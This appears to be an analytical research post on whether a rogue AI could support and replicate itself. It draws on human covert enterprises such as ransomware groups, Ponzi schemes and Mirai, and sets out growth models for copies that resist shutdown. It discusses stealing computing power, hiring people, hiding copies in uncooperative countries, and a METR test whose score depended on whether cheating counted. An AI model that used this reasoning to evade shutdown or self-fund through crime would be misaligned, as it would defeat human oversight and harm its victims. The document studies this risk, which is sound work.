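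An automated summary, Endigest's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025*, gives a median of 34 days to the first payment, down from 38. That median must leave out start-ups that earned nothing, because the share with a paying customer was 20% on day 30 and is unlikely to have reached 50% by day 34. If so, the 20% with a customer by day 30 were at most half of those that earned anything, which means at least 40% of all the start-ups made a sale.

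Covering running costs takes longer. Estrin, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *New Venture Creation and Growth*, interviewed founders of information technology companies in the United States, Germany, Britain and Italy and reconstructed each company's history month by month. They counted a company as breaking even at the first of three consecutive months without a loss. Their averages imply that breaking even typically took about eight months. PSED's figure of 24 months is three times as long, but PSED covers every kind of business, and its count starts at the founder's first step, which can come long before registration.

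A company can pass either study's test without providing its founder a living. For example, it can have positive cash flow while the founder lives on savings or another job. The economist Barton Hamilton estimated in 2000 that Americans who had been in business for ten years earned a median of 35% less than they would have in paid employment. Many presumably covered their living costs, but some must have accepted a low income for years.

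The best available marker of growth is the first hire. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025), which draws on the company's records of start-up ownership, puts the median time from incorporation to first hire at 399 days for companies with one founder and 480 days for companies with several. Investors pay for many first hires, so growth from earnings alone probably takes longer. A few companies grow far faster, reaching $10 million in annual recurring revenue within three months of launch. Stripe's annual letter reports that twice as many companies did so among those launched in 2025 as among those launched in 2024.

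### Which milestone matches an AI paying for its computing?

The right comparison for an AI lies between the second milestone, covering running costs, and the third, covering the founder's living costs, depending on how much its computing power costs. A human start-up can cover its running costs early because its founder works without pay. An AI founder doesn't need food or rent, but it can't work without computing power. In the example, an AI founder that cost $3,000 a month to run would break even in month 16, when the human founder covers living costs. At $300 a month, it would break even in month 3.

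An AI that people are trying to shut down also has to do slightly better than break even. Suppose it loses 5% of its copies each month, and setting up a replacement costs as much as running a copy for two months. It then needs a surplus of 10% of its running costs to keep the same number of copies. To expand, it must reach the fourth milestone.

A founder with a salary from another job can run an unprofitable business for years, which helps explain why a third of PSED's founders were still trying at the end of the study. Under the definition of self-sustaining, that salary counts as a sponsor. An AI without a sponsor would have to stop when its starting money ran out.

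### How long businesses survive

Once a business is running and employs people, it usually lasts much longer than a covert enterprise. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 80% of new workplaces survive their first year, about half survive five years and about 35% survive ten. The chance of closing is therefore about 20% in the first year, 11% a year over the next four, and 7% a year over the five after that.

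A 20% chance of closing within a year is less than 2% a month, compared with roughly 5% to 13% a month for the ransomware groups in Black Kite's data. Some of those groups only changed their names, but part of the difference must come from police and other opponents that a lawful business doesn't face.

The official figures leave out the hardest period because they count a business only once it has an employee. The typical company with one founder in Carta's data reaches that point more than a year after incorporation. PSED covers the earlier period. If a third of founders reach a profit and half of their firms then last five years, about 17 of every 100 people who take the first steps end up with a lasting business, compared with 50 if we used the official figures alone. The estimate of 17 is rough because it combines two different populations.

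### One-person firms and AI tools

More founders now start alone. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that they accounted for 63% of the corporations formed through Stripe Atlas so far in the second quarter of 2026. Carta's share is lower but has also grown, from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. *solo founder raises 50m from kleiner perkins and founders fund* (Solo Founders, 2026) attributes the gap to Stripe counting companies when they incorporate, whereas Carta counts them once they start raising money.

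One person can therefore do all the jobs in a young company, at least for a while. A founder who worked full-time for the 399 days before a first hire would put in about 2,200 hours, well within the range of PSED's estimates.

It has become easier to start a company alone, but not to earn much from it. Among Atlas companies with one founder, median revenue in the first six months fell by 23% in 2025 while top-decile revenue rose by 19%, so the ratio between them grew by about 55%. One likely reason is that cheap tools attract many people who would not otherwise have tried, which lowers the median even if the tools help everyone who uses them. Similarly, more new ransomware groups formed, but they lasted less time.

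The faster first sales and the stronger top companies coincide with the spread of AI coding tools, but the figures don't show that AI caused either change. They cover all Atlas founders, including those who barely use AI, and founders also had better payment and translation services in 2025 than in 2020. A comparison of otherwise similar founders who do and don't rely on AI would be much better evidence.

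### What fills the months

For much of the calendar time in PSED, nobody is working on the business. If the average founder had put in about 1,000 hours over the 22 months before the first interview, they would have worked only about ten hours a week. Many had jobs or looked after a household. The same work would have taken six months full-time, and an AI that worked around the clock at human speed could do it in six weeks if it never had to wait for anyone.

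It would often have to wait, though, for customers to reply, suppliers to deliver, and banks and officials to process forms. Outside investment is especially slow. Hechavarría and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes at least a year on average to secure, and only about 4% of the start-ups they studied got most of their money that way.

The model predicted that 43% of the few start-ups funded mainly by outside investors would have become new firms after 100 months, compared with 26% of the rest. The statistical evidence for this gap was borderline. Investors also choose businesses that already look promising, so their money may explain only part of it. A rogue AI would almost certainly be in the group without such funding.

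Trust also builds slowly. A new firm has no reviews, no past customers to recommend it and no credit history, and it can't get them much sooner by working harder. The founder may spend only a few hours a week on work that builds trust, such as answering complaints and delivering on time, but customers have to see it done repeatedly. North Korea's IT workers shortened this wait by using other people's identities and work histories.

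Founders spend most of the remaining time finding something that sells. Reynolds found that start-ups were more likely to become profitable, and did so sooner, when founders promoted the business, organised the firm and set up production. Business planning mostly helped founders decide sooner to give up. Hechavarría and colleagues, however, found that planning and financial projections made a new firm more likely. The two analyses share much of their data, so the effect of planning seems to depend on the statistical model.

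Estrin and colleagues found a strong trade-off between how innovative a company's product was and how quickly the company broke even. The trade-off between breaking even quickly and earning more revenue was much weaker. An AI that only needed to cover its costs could sell something ordinary, which would be faster and probably require less judgment.

### Is the search one long task?

A founder's day consists of small pieces of work, such as calling a customer, changing a price or fixing a web page. In *What Do Entrepreneurs Actually Do?*, Mueller, Volery and von Siemens (2012) observed twelve entrepreneurs, half of them in the start-up stage, and described their behaviour on a continuum that begins with single, discrete actions. The search could still be a long task if the founder needs the understanding built up between these actions, for example by remembering the last twenty conversations,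 to know what to try next.

Estrin and colleagues offer some support for this view. Companies whose founders put in 10% more work scored about 3% better on a measure that combined speed, revenue and innovation. Work by employees and outside contractors had no detectable effect. Founders may know things about the business that they can't easily pass on, which would make their work hard to divide. They may also work harder because they own the company, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

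Reynolds, by contrast, found that education, work history and experience with other start-ups had only modest effects on whether a start-up became profitable. If success depended on accumulated understanding, experienced founders should have a large advantage. But selling one product may teach a founder little about who will buy another, so this is weak evidence about the value of context built up within a single search. Pirzada (2022), in *Founder's Human Capital and the Entrepreneurial Process Duration*, found that previous start-up experience led to earlier profits mainly for firms that sold abroad.

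On balance, the search looks more like a series of short trials than like METR's debugging example. A founder can usually write down what each trial involved, who bought the product and what the others objected to, and someone else can read those notes before planning the next trial. Choosing what to try next is harder to hand over. It might take only an hour, but as with the founder's five-year lease, the time it takes doesn't reflect how hard it is. In Estrin and colleagues' data, founders' labour and capital explained only about 25% of the variation in results, so much of the rest could come from good judgment and luck.

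If luck matters most, the number of trials matters more than the length of each one. Suppose each product has a 5% chance of selling well enough to cover costs, and it takes a month to find out. One person trying one product at a time would need 14 trials, or 14 months, for an even chance of success. Fourteen copies of an AI could try one product each and finish in a month, if they could afford it. An agent that could run only one trial at a time and had enough money for six months would have about a 26% chance of finding a product that covers its costs. If it already does each trial competently, cheaper trials would improve its chances more than a longer time horizon would.

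## Do these enterprises contain any single task that takes weeks?

Mirai's control software, which took up to 170 hours, is the only datable piece of work in the enterprises described so far that may have kept one person busy for weeks. Nobody recorded how long the longest task took in any of the other enterprises, so estimates for them depend on how people described their work.

In the table, R marks something a source recorded, E an estimate based on recorded facts, and U something unknown. The rows for employee fraud, Ponzi schemes, booters and start-ups describe typical cases or pooled evidence, and the other three each describe a single group.

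| Enterprise | Time to first income | Calendar time | Labour time | Team size | Services bought in | Longest indivisible task | Cause of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against an employer | U | 12 months (R) | U | 1 or more (R) | U | Hours, for expense claims (E) | Tips in 43% of cases (R) |
| Ponzi scheme | U | 3.1 years (R) | U | 1 in 57% of cases (R) | Paid recruiters in 27% of cases (R) | U | SEC action or lack of money (R) |
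| North Korean IT group | 5 months for one worker (R) | At least 6 years (R) | 1.5 million hours (E) | At least 130 (R) | Identities, addresses, bank access (R) | U | No recorded end |
| Mirai's creators | 2–3 months (E) | 3 months, or 8 with click fraud (R) | Up to 1,500 hours (E) | 3 (R) | U | Up to 170 hours (E) | FBI investigation (R) |
| Booter | U | Almost a year for one provider (R) | U | U | Servers, attack capacity (R) | A day or two (E) | Boredom, takedowns (R) |
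| Conti | U | 2 years, or over 6 with predecessors (E) | 270,000 hours for one manager's staff (E) | 81 under one manager (R) | Affiliates on commission (R) | U, possibly several weeks | Leak of its files (E) |
| Lawful start-up | 34 days from incorporation, if it sells anything (R) | 24 months to a profit (R) | 1,000 to several thousand hours to a profit (E) | 1.7 on average (R) | Payments, company registration (R) | U | Founder gives up in 39% of cases (R) |

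Total labour time varies across the enterprises by a factor of about 1,000, but no estimate of the longest task is above 170 hours. The big enterprises appear to have reached their totals by adding people and repeating work. But the two biggest have no estimate for their longest task, so the table doesn't rule out longer tasks.

### The case that no long task is needed

An enterprise can buy the hardest work instead of doing it. The security company Rapid7 (2025) reports that leaked chats showed the ransomware group Black Basta spending ransom money on software flaws unknown to the software's makers. A buyer only has to negotiate for a flaw that an expert might need weeks to find. Collier and colleagues describe a similar division of labor in much of cybercrime, where a very small core of people writes the tools, a slightly wider group packages and sells them, and far larger groups use them.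 Once Jha had published Mirai's code, other operators could run a botnet without writing the control software. An industry may therefore contain tasks that take weeks without every enterprise in it having to do one.

Operators can also work in short cycles. *Tracking What Works* (2026) studied campaigns that spread data-stealing programs disguised as software or game tools, and found a median of 22 days between the first and last observed infections. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors* (2025) followed groups that ran fake online shops, and found that some subgroups lasted less than four months. In one large group, several subgroups shrank in May 2023 and another appeared in June to replace them. One other subgroup stayed active throughout.

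Even work that seems to need judgment can follow a script. Gray and colleagues recount that a disgruntled affiliate leaked Conti's internal training materials in August 2021, so the group had written down at least some of its methods for newcomers. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analysed 51 leaked negotiations between victims and affiliates of LockBit, a ransomware group dating back to 2019, and found that the affiliates used a stable playbook. A ransom negotiation might take weeks of calendar time, but someone with the playbook and the chat history could probably take over partway through.

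Most of the remaining work is the upkeep that booter operators found so boring.

### The case for a long task

Someone still has to keep a strategy consistent for months. LockBit grew from a 2019 prototype called "ABCD" into software that ran on several operating systems, and somebody presumably decided what to build next and which partners to accept. Conti's managers had similar responsibilities. This work is a series of shorter tasks if a replacement could read the records and carry on, but it looks more like METR's debugging example if the replacement would make poor decisions for months.

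In *Come at the king, you best not miss*, Berlusconi (2021) used wiretaps from an Italian police investigation to study a network that brought cocaine and hashish from Spain to Italy. In June 2009, a miscommunication between two police forces led one of them to arrest the network's main broker, whose transport company moved the drugs. The other force kept listening for another year. The network continued to operate until police arrested most of its members, though it moved fewer consignments and its members limited their contact with each other.

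Of the 63 people whom police observed before the broker's arrest, only 27 appeared in the following six and a half months, along with 41 newcomers. Some of the missing 36 may have stayed off the phone. A business that survives this much turnover can't depend on one person's unbroken work. The fall in consignments suggests the broker had contacts or knowledge the others couldn't fully replace.

Morselli and Petit (2007) are less optimistic about adapting in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*. The network they studied became less centralised as police targeted it, and they suggest that its flexibility may have contributed to a worse collapse. Each adjustment may be quick to make, but somebody has to foresee their combined effect.

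Ponzi schemes are the best evidence for a long task, because one person often maintains a single story for years. But much of that story is numbers, and a colleague with an accurate ledger could probably write the next investor statement. The schemer avoids keeping that ledger or hiring that colleague because either could become evidence in court. This makes the work hard to divide, even if no part of it is very difficult.

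Partners who may cheat are another continuing problem. Each deal takes little time to make, but judging whom to trust is harder. ALPHV, one of the largest ransomware groups, disappeared after what GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Ransomware Report April 2024* (2024) calls an "exit scam", in which operators vanish with money they owe their affiliates. Affiliates can also leave whenever they like. Cable, Gray and McCoy's *Showing the Receipts* (2024) found that affiliates tended to keep a larger percentage of larger ransoms, perhaps because operators had to offer more to retain those who brought in the most money.

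Booters, short malware campaigns and routine employee fraud support the case that short tasks are enough. Most of the North Korean scheme's own operations do too, although its workers' programming jobs may have included long tasks that the indictment doesn't describe. Mirai supports this case for everyone who used the code after its release, but perhaps not for the person who wrote it. Ponzi schemes and Conti's management support the opposing case, but their difficulty seems to lie more in secrecy and judgment than in weeks of continuous work. The start-up founder's search could support either case.

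### Why covert enterprises stay small

Illegal businesses tend to be small and short-lived. The economist Peter Reuter explained why in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, a 1985 essay for the US National Institute of Justice that builds on a study of illegal betting and moneylending in New York in the 1970s.

The main threat to the owner is the staff, because they know the most about the business and police will usually let a junior person go in return for information about a senior one. Owners therefore keep work groups small and tell each person as little as possible. They also struggle to borrow, because no reputable auditor will check their books and no court will enforce the loan, so they have to fund growth from profits. Customers tend to be loyal to the person they deal with, so the owner has little of value to pass on. This limits the business's growth to one owner's career, which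 prison or murder may cut short.

Reuter's argument about the size of firms also has consequences for task length. Secrecy gives owners a strong reason to divide work into pieces that need little context, though the owner still has to understand the whole. Short expected lives also discourage long projects. At the 13% monthly risk of disappearing implied by Black Kite's latest figures, a group has only a 43% chance of lasting the six months needed to finish a six-month project. Covert groups may therefore avoid long tasks that would have been worthwhile for a safer business, but if they support themselves anyway, those tasks weren't necessary.

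Few workers in these businesses seem to have been reliable on short tasks. Reuter mentions an undercover police officer who rose quickly in an illegal lottery because, the officer said, turning up on time at the right place counted as outstanding performance.

In 2007, Morselli, Giguère and Petit described the owner's dilemma as a trade-off between efficiency and security. Network members who talk often and act quickly give police more to observe, but sharing less and dealing mainly with people they trust slows them down. They argued that the balance depends partly on "time-to-task", or how long a group can wait before it has to act. A drug ring needs regular sales, whereas a terrorist cell might prepare for years. Time-to-task is calendar time, so a long time-to-task doesn't imply that the work includes a long task that can't be divided.

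The evidence for a simple rule is mixed. Crossley notes that the structures of terrorist and criminal networks vary in practice. Manzi and Calderoni's *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026) reports that studies have not consistently found the expected divide between terrorist and criminal groups.

They also tested the trade-off in a computer model fitted to a drug organisation in Naples, running each version 1,000 times over five simulated years. Without major police operations, about 85% of efficient organisations survived, compared with fewer than half of secure ones. A single operation after two years that arrested 10% of members reduced survival to 49% for efficient organisations and 17% for secure ones. If it arrested 40%, survival fell to 19% and 15%. In a second version, efficient organisations attracted more police attention, and secure ones gained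 an advantage as arrests became heavier. They chose how much extra attention efficiency would attract, so the direction of these results is more informative than the percentages.

### Inability or enforcement?

A longer time horizon should help an AI last longer if covert groups fail because they can't do difficult work, but it might help much less if they fail because police shut them down.

Direct police action can't explain most of the endings of ransomware groups. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024), collected data on 134 groups from February 2020 to March 2024 and found 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions and server takedowns. Even if each intervention had hit a different group, 105 groups would have faced none. Of the 17 groups that were still publishing victims' names when an intervention came, eight continued, seven stopped and two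 changed their names. Those that continued usually had fewer victims afterwards.

Other groups destroyed themselves. Black Basta named its last victim on 11 January 2025, and chats leaked the next month revealed infighting. ALPHV cheated its partners. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) lists eight prominent groups that had stopped naming new victims by mid-2025, for varied reasons.

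Enforcement also works indirectly, so the recorded cause of a collapse can omit it. In Manzi and Calderoni's model, about 97% of collapses happened because the organisation could no longer cover its costs, but arrests had often started the decline. The threat of informers that Reuter describes restricts a business even if police never visit it.

For years the Russian state left its cybercriminals almost entirely alone. According to Recorded Future (2025), a security company, Russian police made high-profile arrests and seizures after an international campaign called Operation Endgame began in May 2024. The shorter lives of Black Kite's 2025 groups are consistent with enforcement pressure, but the number of groups was also rising, so competition could explain them too.

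Lack of ability probably matters too, but mostly not the kind of ability that a time horizon measures. The known endings involve tips, arrests, quarrels, cheating, boredom and lack of money. Of the four North Korean jobs that ended for a known reason, one ended because of poor work. No record describes a group that failed because nobody could finish a task lasting several weeks. But such failures may be nearly invisible, since a group that never gets its software working has no victims and leaves no record.

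### Biases in the record

Police and researchers see an unrepresentative sample of covert enterprises. Meurs and colleagues found that authorities were more likely to act against groups with many victims, large corporate victims or long-running websites. ACFE asked the examiners it surveyed about their largest case. Big, complex operations seem more likely to include a long task, so this bias probably makes L look too high. But the record also omits people who were never caught. If they succeeded through months of careful planning, their absence makes L look too low.

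Leaked chats have a clearer bias. They can miss long solitary work, which makes L look too low. Gray and colleagues' main analysis concentrated on one of Conti's chat servers and left out most of the 88,110 messages on another, which was used by the people who broke into victims' networks. One manager also asked coworkers for other ways to communicate, which Gray and colleagues took as a sign that more specialised work happened elsewhere.

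Rebranding makes groups look shorter-lived than they are. *Examining the activities and careers of ransomware criminal groups*, an Australian Institute of Criminology (AIC) study of 865 attacks in four countries from 2020 to 2022, found that groups lasted 1.36 years on average. That average may be too low even for each name, because a three-year study can miss the beginning or end of a group's career. Meurs and colleagues identified 19 groups that had changed their names. Cable and colleagues traced ransoms from supposedly separate groups to common destinations, another sign of continuity. Counting each name as a new enterprise hides strategies that people pursued under several names, which again makes L look too low.

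A snapshot has the opposite effect on estimates of lifespan, because it overrepresents enterprises that last. Suppose ten operations start every month, nine of which last one month and one of which lasts 24 months. On any given day, nine short-lived and 24 long-lived operations are active. The long-lived ones make up 24/33, or about 73%, of active operations, but only 10% of those that start. An observer would conclude that most operations last two years, although the typical one lasts a month.

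Real data show a similar pattern. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Ransomware Report November 2023* attributed 82% of the ransomware victims observed that month to groups at least six months old. That figure counts victims, so it also gives more weight to the most active groups. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found that 17% of web domains used in text-message scams went offline within ten days, but only 21% of the rest did over the next 90 days.

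If long-lived enterprises depend more on sustained strategy, a snapshot overstates L for enterprises in general. It still makes sense to study the long-lived ones, because a self-sustaining AI would have to be one of them. But without data on the ones that failed, we can't tell whether the survivors had an ability the others lacked or were just luckier.

### Premises 1 and 2 on the human evidence

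Selection bias matters less for premise 1 than for premise 2, because one well-documented exception would refute premise 1. That exception would have to cover its costs without a sponsor, last for a year or so while others tried to stop it, and leave a full record of who did what. No case here meets all three conditions. Employee fraudsters had salaries, and the North Koreans had a state sponsor. Mirai's creators gave up their original botnet after two months, and Conti's record is incomplete. Booters come closest, since customers paid for them and the operators described their work in detail, but nobody recorded what a typical booter earned.

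Premise 1 therefore holds in a weak form. Every enterprise in the table needed someone who could complete tasks lasting hours, and probably a day or two. The minimum may be longer, but nothing in the record shows that it is.

Premise 2, that L is weeks or more, has little support. It is probably false for small operators who rent services and reuse other people's software. It could still be true for whoever builds a large operation or writes its first software, and the biases that could hide a long task are good reasons not to rule it out. METR may still be right to expect that rogue replication would need "much more complex operations", but in the human cases most of the complexity was spread across many people and many short jobs.

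Even if L were as high as Mirai's 170 hours, an evaluator might not be able to tell whether a model had reached it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it measured a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

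## Which human burdens would an AI escape, and which would it take on?

Some of what ended human covert enterprises, such as boredom, would hardly affect an AI, so the human record could make rogue replication look harder than it is. But an AI would also have to do things a human gang doesn't, such as pay for computing power from its first hour. How fair the comparison is depends on how these differences affect a copy's profit and survival.

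### What an AI wouldn't need or fear

Conti's payroll averaged $1,806 a month per person, or about $11 an hour for full-time work. Qu and colleagues cite an AI model whose developer reports operating costs of about $1 an hour under certain configurations. An hour of the model's work may be worth much less than an hour of a skilled programmer's, but a tenfold difference in hourly cost would pay for many failed attempts. An AI can also work all 168 hours of the week, though a new business would still spend months waiting for other people.

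Recruitment is probably a bigger advantage. A ransomware group that wants another programmer has to find, train and pay one, and the new hire can later go to the police. An AI can start a copy of itself, which immediately has the same skills, and has the same context if it receives the same notes. Unlike the employees Reuter described, a copy has no prison sentence to reduce by informing. But investigators who seize its machine may be able to read everything stored there, so if every copy holds all the records, one seizure could reveal more than one arrest does.

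An AI wouldn't quit out of boredom, as many booter operators did, but its performance might decline. Agents work from their own earlier output, and Qu and colleagues warn that small early errors can spread through everything that follows.

Prison stops some people by locking them up and others by frightening them. Jha, for example, gave up Mirai before anyone had charged him. The threat of prison wouldn't deter an AI, but shutting down its machines would stop it as effectively as a cell stops a fraudster. The threat would still deter people. Courts currently hold developers, deployers or operators liable for what an AI system does, and anyone who knowingly helped a rogue AI would risk prison.

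### What an AI would need instead

Unlike a founder living on savings, an AI stops working when nobody pays for its computing power, and the strongest models need expensive specialised chips. Storing a model costs far less than running it, so an AI could save money by shutting down when it had no work, but it would then miss customers and any warning of trouble.

An AI also has no legal identity, which makes it hard to open a bank account. Qu and colleagues expect that self-funding agents would have to rely on cryptocurrency and suppliers that accept it. This would limit where an agent could buy computing power and who could pay it. North Korea's IT workers had a similar problem and solved it by paying other people.

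Some steps also need a person to be physically present. Online marketplaces already let AI agents hire people for physical errands, according to Qu and colleagues. An AI escapes the burdens of having staff only in work that is entirely digital, because the people it hires want wages, fear prison and can inform on it.

Finally, an AI needs copies that don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose it has 200 copies, each with an independent 10% chance of failing in any month. It is practically impossible for all 200 to fail in the same month. But if there is also a 5% monthly chance of an event that stops every copy, such as the loss of the only supplier willing to host them, the population has an even chance of lasting about 13 and a half months, which is about as long as Black Kite's 2024 ransomware groups typically lasted. Having 2,000 copies instead of 200 wouldn't help.

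Computer worms, programs that copy themselves between machines, show how much a shared weakness matters. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries by exploiting a single vulnerability, according to CleverHans, a research website. One patch could therefore stop it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that a worm run by AI agents would lack this weakness because it adapts to each target. But copies of the same model would still share some failures, since if one copy fails a task on every attempt, a thousand copies presumably would too.

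### The condition for growth

These needs and advantages all affect whether a population of copies grows or shrinks. Suppose each copy earns e dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and setting up a new copy costs k dollars. If the copies spend their whole surplus on copying, each one produces

(e − c) / k

new copies a day. Let h be the daily loss rate, meaning the share of copies that fail or get shut down each day. The population grows only if

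(e − c) / k > h

If h is constant, a copy lasts 1/h days on average, so the condition requires the average copy to last long enough to pay for its replacement.

Suppose a copy earns $40 a day, costs $30 a day to run, and needs $100 to set up another. (These numbers are invented, though $30 a day is not far from the vendor's $1 an hour.) Each copy's surplus of $10 a day pays for a new copy every ten days, so the population grows only if copies survive more than ten days on average. If they survive 20 days on average, the population gains 10% a day and loses 5%, so it doubles in about 14 days. If they survive eight days on average, the population halves about every four weeks, even though each copy still earns more than it costs to run.

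The result depends heavily on earnings, because the surplus is a small difference between two larger numbers. The table shows how long copies would have to last if one assumption changed and a new copy still cost $100.

| Change to the example | Daily surplus per copy | Average life needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 10 days |
| Earnings fall by an eighth | $5 | 20 days |
| Human helpers take 14% of earnings | $4.40 | 23 days |
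| Human helpers take 30% of earnings | −$2 | Cannot grow |
| Running costs halve | $25 | 4 days |
| Computing power is free | $40 | 2.5 days |

The helpers' shares match what the American manager's network and the interview stand-in took in the North Korean scheme. At a 14% share, copies that last 20 days would slowly die out. An AI that had to hire people on those terms would need to earn more or keep its copies running much longer.

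### Where task length enters

Task length does not appear in the condition. It matters through earnings, if longer tasks bring in more money, and through survival, if a more capable agent makes fewer fatal mistakes. (It could also reduce k a little, if failed attempts make up much of the cost of setting up a copy.)

A longer horizon might not help if it requires a more expensive model. Suppose a stronger model earns $80 a day, twice as much as the one in the example, and its copies last 40 days instead of 20. If it costs $75 a day to run and $250 to copy, then for each existing copy, the population gains 0.02 copies a day and loses 0.025. The stronger model therefore dies out, while the weaker one doubles every two weeks.

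METR's horizon charts don't show which case is more realistic, because they leave out what the work costs. Ord points out this omission in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* and asks whether an AI's hourly cost rises with the length of task it can do.

*Agent economics*, an estimate published on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026, describes one way that task length could limit earnings. It uses Ord's original half-life model, in which an agent with a half-life of T hours needs 2^(t/T) attempts on average to complete a task of t hours. A person's cost rises only in proportion to the length of the task. If an attempt costs the agent a dollars per hour of task length and a person charges w dollars an hour, the agent is cheaper only when

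t < T × log₂(w/a)

If a person charges 32 times as much as the agent, the agent can compete on tasks of up to five half-lives. Halving the cost of computing raises this limit only to six half-lives, whereas doubling the half-life, T, doubles it. According to the forum estimate, the limit depends much more on reliability than on the cost of computing.

The conclusion depends on a constant hazard, an assumption Ord has since dropped. With a falling hazard (k = 0.6 in Hamilton's curve), the limit in the same example would be about 15 half-lives. More importantly, the boundary shows which jobs an agent could do profitably, and a rogue AI needs only enough of those jobs. A steady supply of two-hour jobs at a profit of $10 a day would satisfy the growth condition as well as one month-long contract would.

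### When copies work together

So far each copy has worked alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, compare this case with one in which copies cooperate. Their model is about gaining computing resources by hacking instead of buying them, but it has the same form. Over a fixed interval, each agent has a chance q of succeeding, a success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members. It grows if

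κq > μ

The model includes the calendar time an attempt takes, since a longer attempt leaves more time for losses, but it too leaves out task length. Difficulty affects growth only through the chance of success.

When agents work alone, the size of the population doesn't affect this condition, because a thousand agents gain and lose ten times as many members as a hundred do. If agents pool their discoveries, however, a larger group may succeed more often, and the population may grow above some critical size and shrink below it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect and have observed it in animals that depend on cooperation.

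In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to grow, so it shrinks. A group of more than about 463 identical agents would grow. They chose these numbers for illustration, and the threshold depends heavily on how much cooperation helps. By their formula, doubling the benefit of cooperation would lower the threshold to about 86.

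A time horizon measured on one agent can't reveal such a threshold, and there is little other data. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. They recommend testing larger groups in controlled environments before deploying them.

### Could a rogue AI compete?

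Even a capable rogue AI might be unable to earn a surplus, because it would have to compete with companies that use the same or better models. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online essay, argues that any company could start a new AI worker for less than a lone rogue AI would pay to keep running. The companies get bulk discounts on computing power, already have customers, and can sign contracts and use banks. If they compete with each other, the price of AI work should fall towards their own costs. A rogue AI with higher costs would then lose money on every job. In the example, its revenue would only have to fall by an eighth for growth to stop.

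Qu and colleagues accept that an agent's costs may exceed its earnings for now, but they expect cheaper computing to make more kinds of work profitable. They also point out that one narrow line of profitable work, or occasional profitable periods, could be enough. But cheaper computing also helps the agent's competitors, which weakens the first argument. If earnings, running costs and the cost of a new copy all halve, the growth rate stays the same. A rogue AI gains only where the price of its work falls more slowly than its costs, for example in work that people still do at human wages.

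An AI could also steal computing power. CleverHans describes how an AI-driven worm could use the machines it takes over to support further attacks. Crawley and Tanaka cite a precedent in cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. An AI with free computing power wouldn't have to outbid anyone, and in the example its copies would need to last only two and a half days.

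But theft probably also shortens their lives. Chips that can run the strongest models are valuable, so their owners have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. Ordinary home computers get less attention but can run only smaller models, and defenders would have better ones. Stealing computing power therefore helps only if it lowers costs by more than it raises losses, which is uncertain.

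Crime might also pay better because law-abiding companies stay out of it. Qu and colleagues worry that even an agent launched for a harmless purpose could drift towards illegal work if that work earned more. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* replies that a rogue AI would face competition in crime too, since cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would also use AI and would be happy to "corner that market".

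No human criminal group has monopolized ransomware. In Black Kite's data, new groups kept entering the market, but recent ones typically lasted less than five months. This suggests that criminal competitors would do more to shorten a rogue AI's life than to prevent it from starting. The data can't show what would happen if those competitors could also copy their best workers.

The economic objection is strong against a rogue AI that rents computing power and sells ordinary work, but much weaker against one that steals computing power or supports itself through crime, in which case the main question is how long its copies survive.

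### Could people shut them all down?

Researchers disagree about whether people could eliminate rogue AIs of roughly human ability. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that the world was approaching a point of no return and called for a nonproliferation treaty. Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR, thought that shutting down all rogue AI operations "might be quite tough", but that people could certainly limit their scale (*All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*). Wijk would also be surprised if rogue agents could compete with lawful organisations that had far more chips.

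The best argument for persistence is that a population can survive a high average loss rate if some copies are in places where losses are low. Suppose 950 of 1,000 copies are in places where they last five days on average, and the other 50 are somewhere they last 20. With the earnings in the example, the first group shrinks by 10% a day and the second grows by 5%. The total falls to about 250 in three and a half weeks, which would make a campaign to remove them look successful. After two months it is back above 1,000, and nearly all the copies are in the safer place. To eliminate the population, people would have to keep losses high everywhere, including in countries that don't cooperate.

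Defenders would also have to want to stop the AI, and they might not respond much to one that earned its money lawfully and harmed nobody. Decentralisation would make stopping it harder. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Guan and colleagues as writing that their worm has "no single point of control" that defenders could take offline. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control by governments and cloud providers would affect how common self-sustaining agents are but couldn't rule them out.

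The best argument on the other side is that growth makes an AI easier to find. A few copies might escape notice, but a population that spent millions of dollars on computing power would be a large criminal organisation, and investigators have many ways to discover those. Suppose the daily loss rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point for every 100 copies. In the example, growth would stop at 500 copies, because replacing the 50 copies lost each day would use up their combined daily surplus of $5,000.

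Defenders would also have far more computing power and could use stronger models. Import AI suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents to act like white blood cells. If losses reached 10% a day even for the last few copies in the safest places, the population in the example would die out. Defenders might not have to find every copy. If copies depend on cooperation, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, defenders could push their number below the critical size and the rest would decline on their own.

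The two sides are therefore often arguing about different outcomes. A population stuck at 500 copies would confirm Wijk's view that elimination is hard, but it would also support those who think rogue AIs would remain a minor problem. They actually disagree about how quickly the best-hidden copies would disappear once people were seriously looking for them, which nobody has measured.

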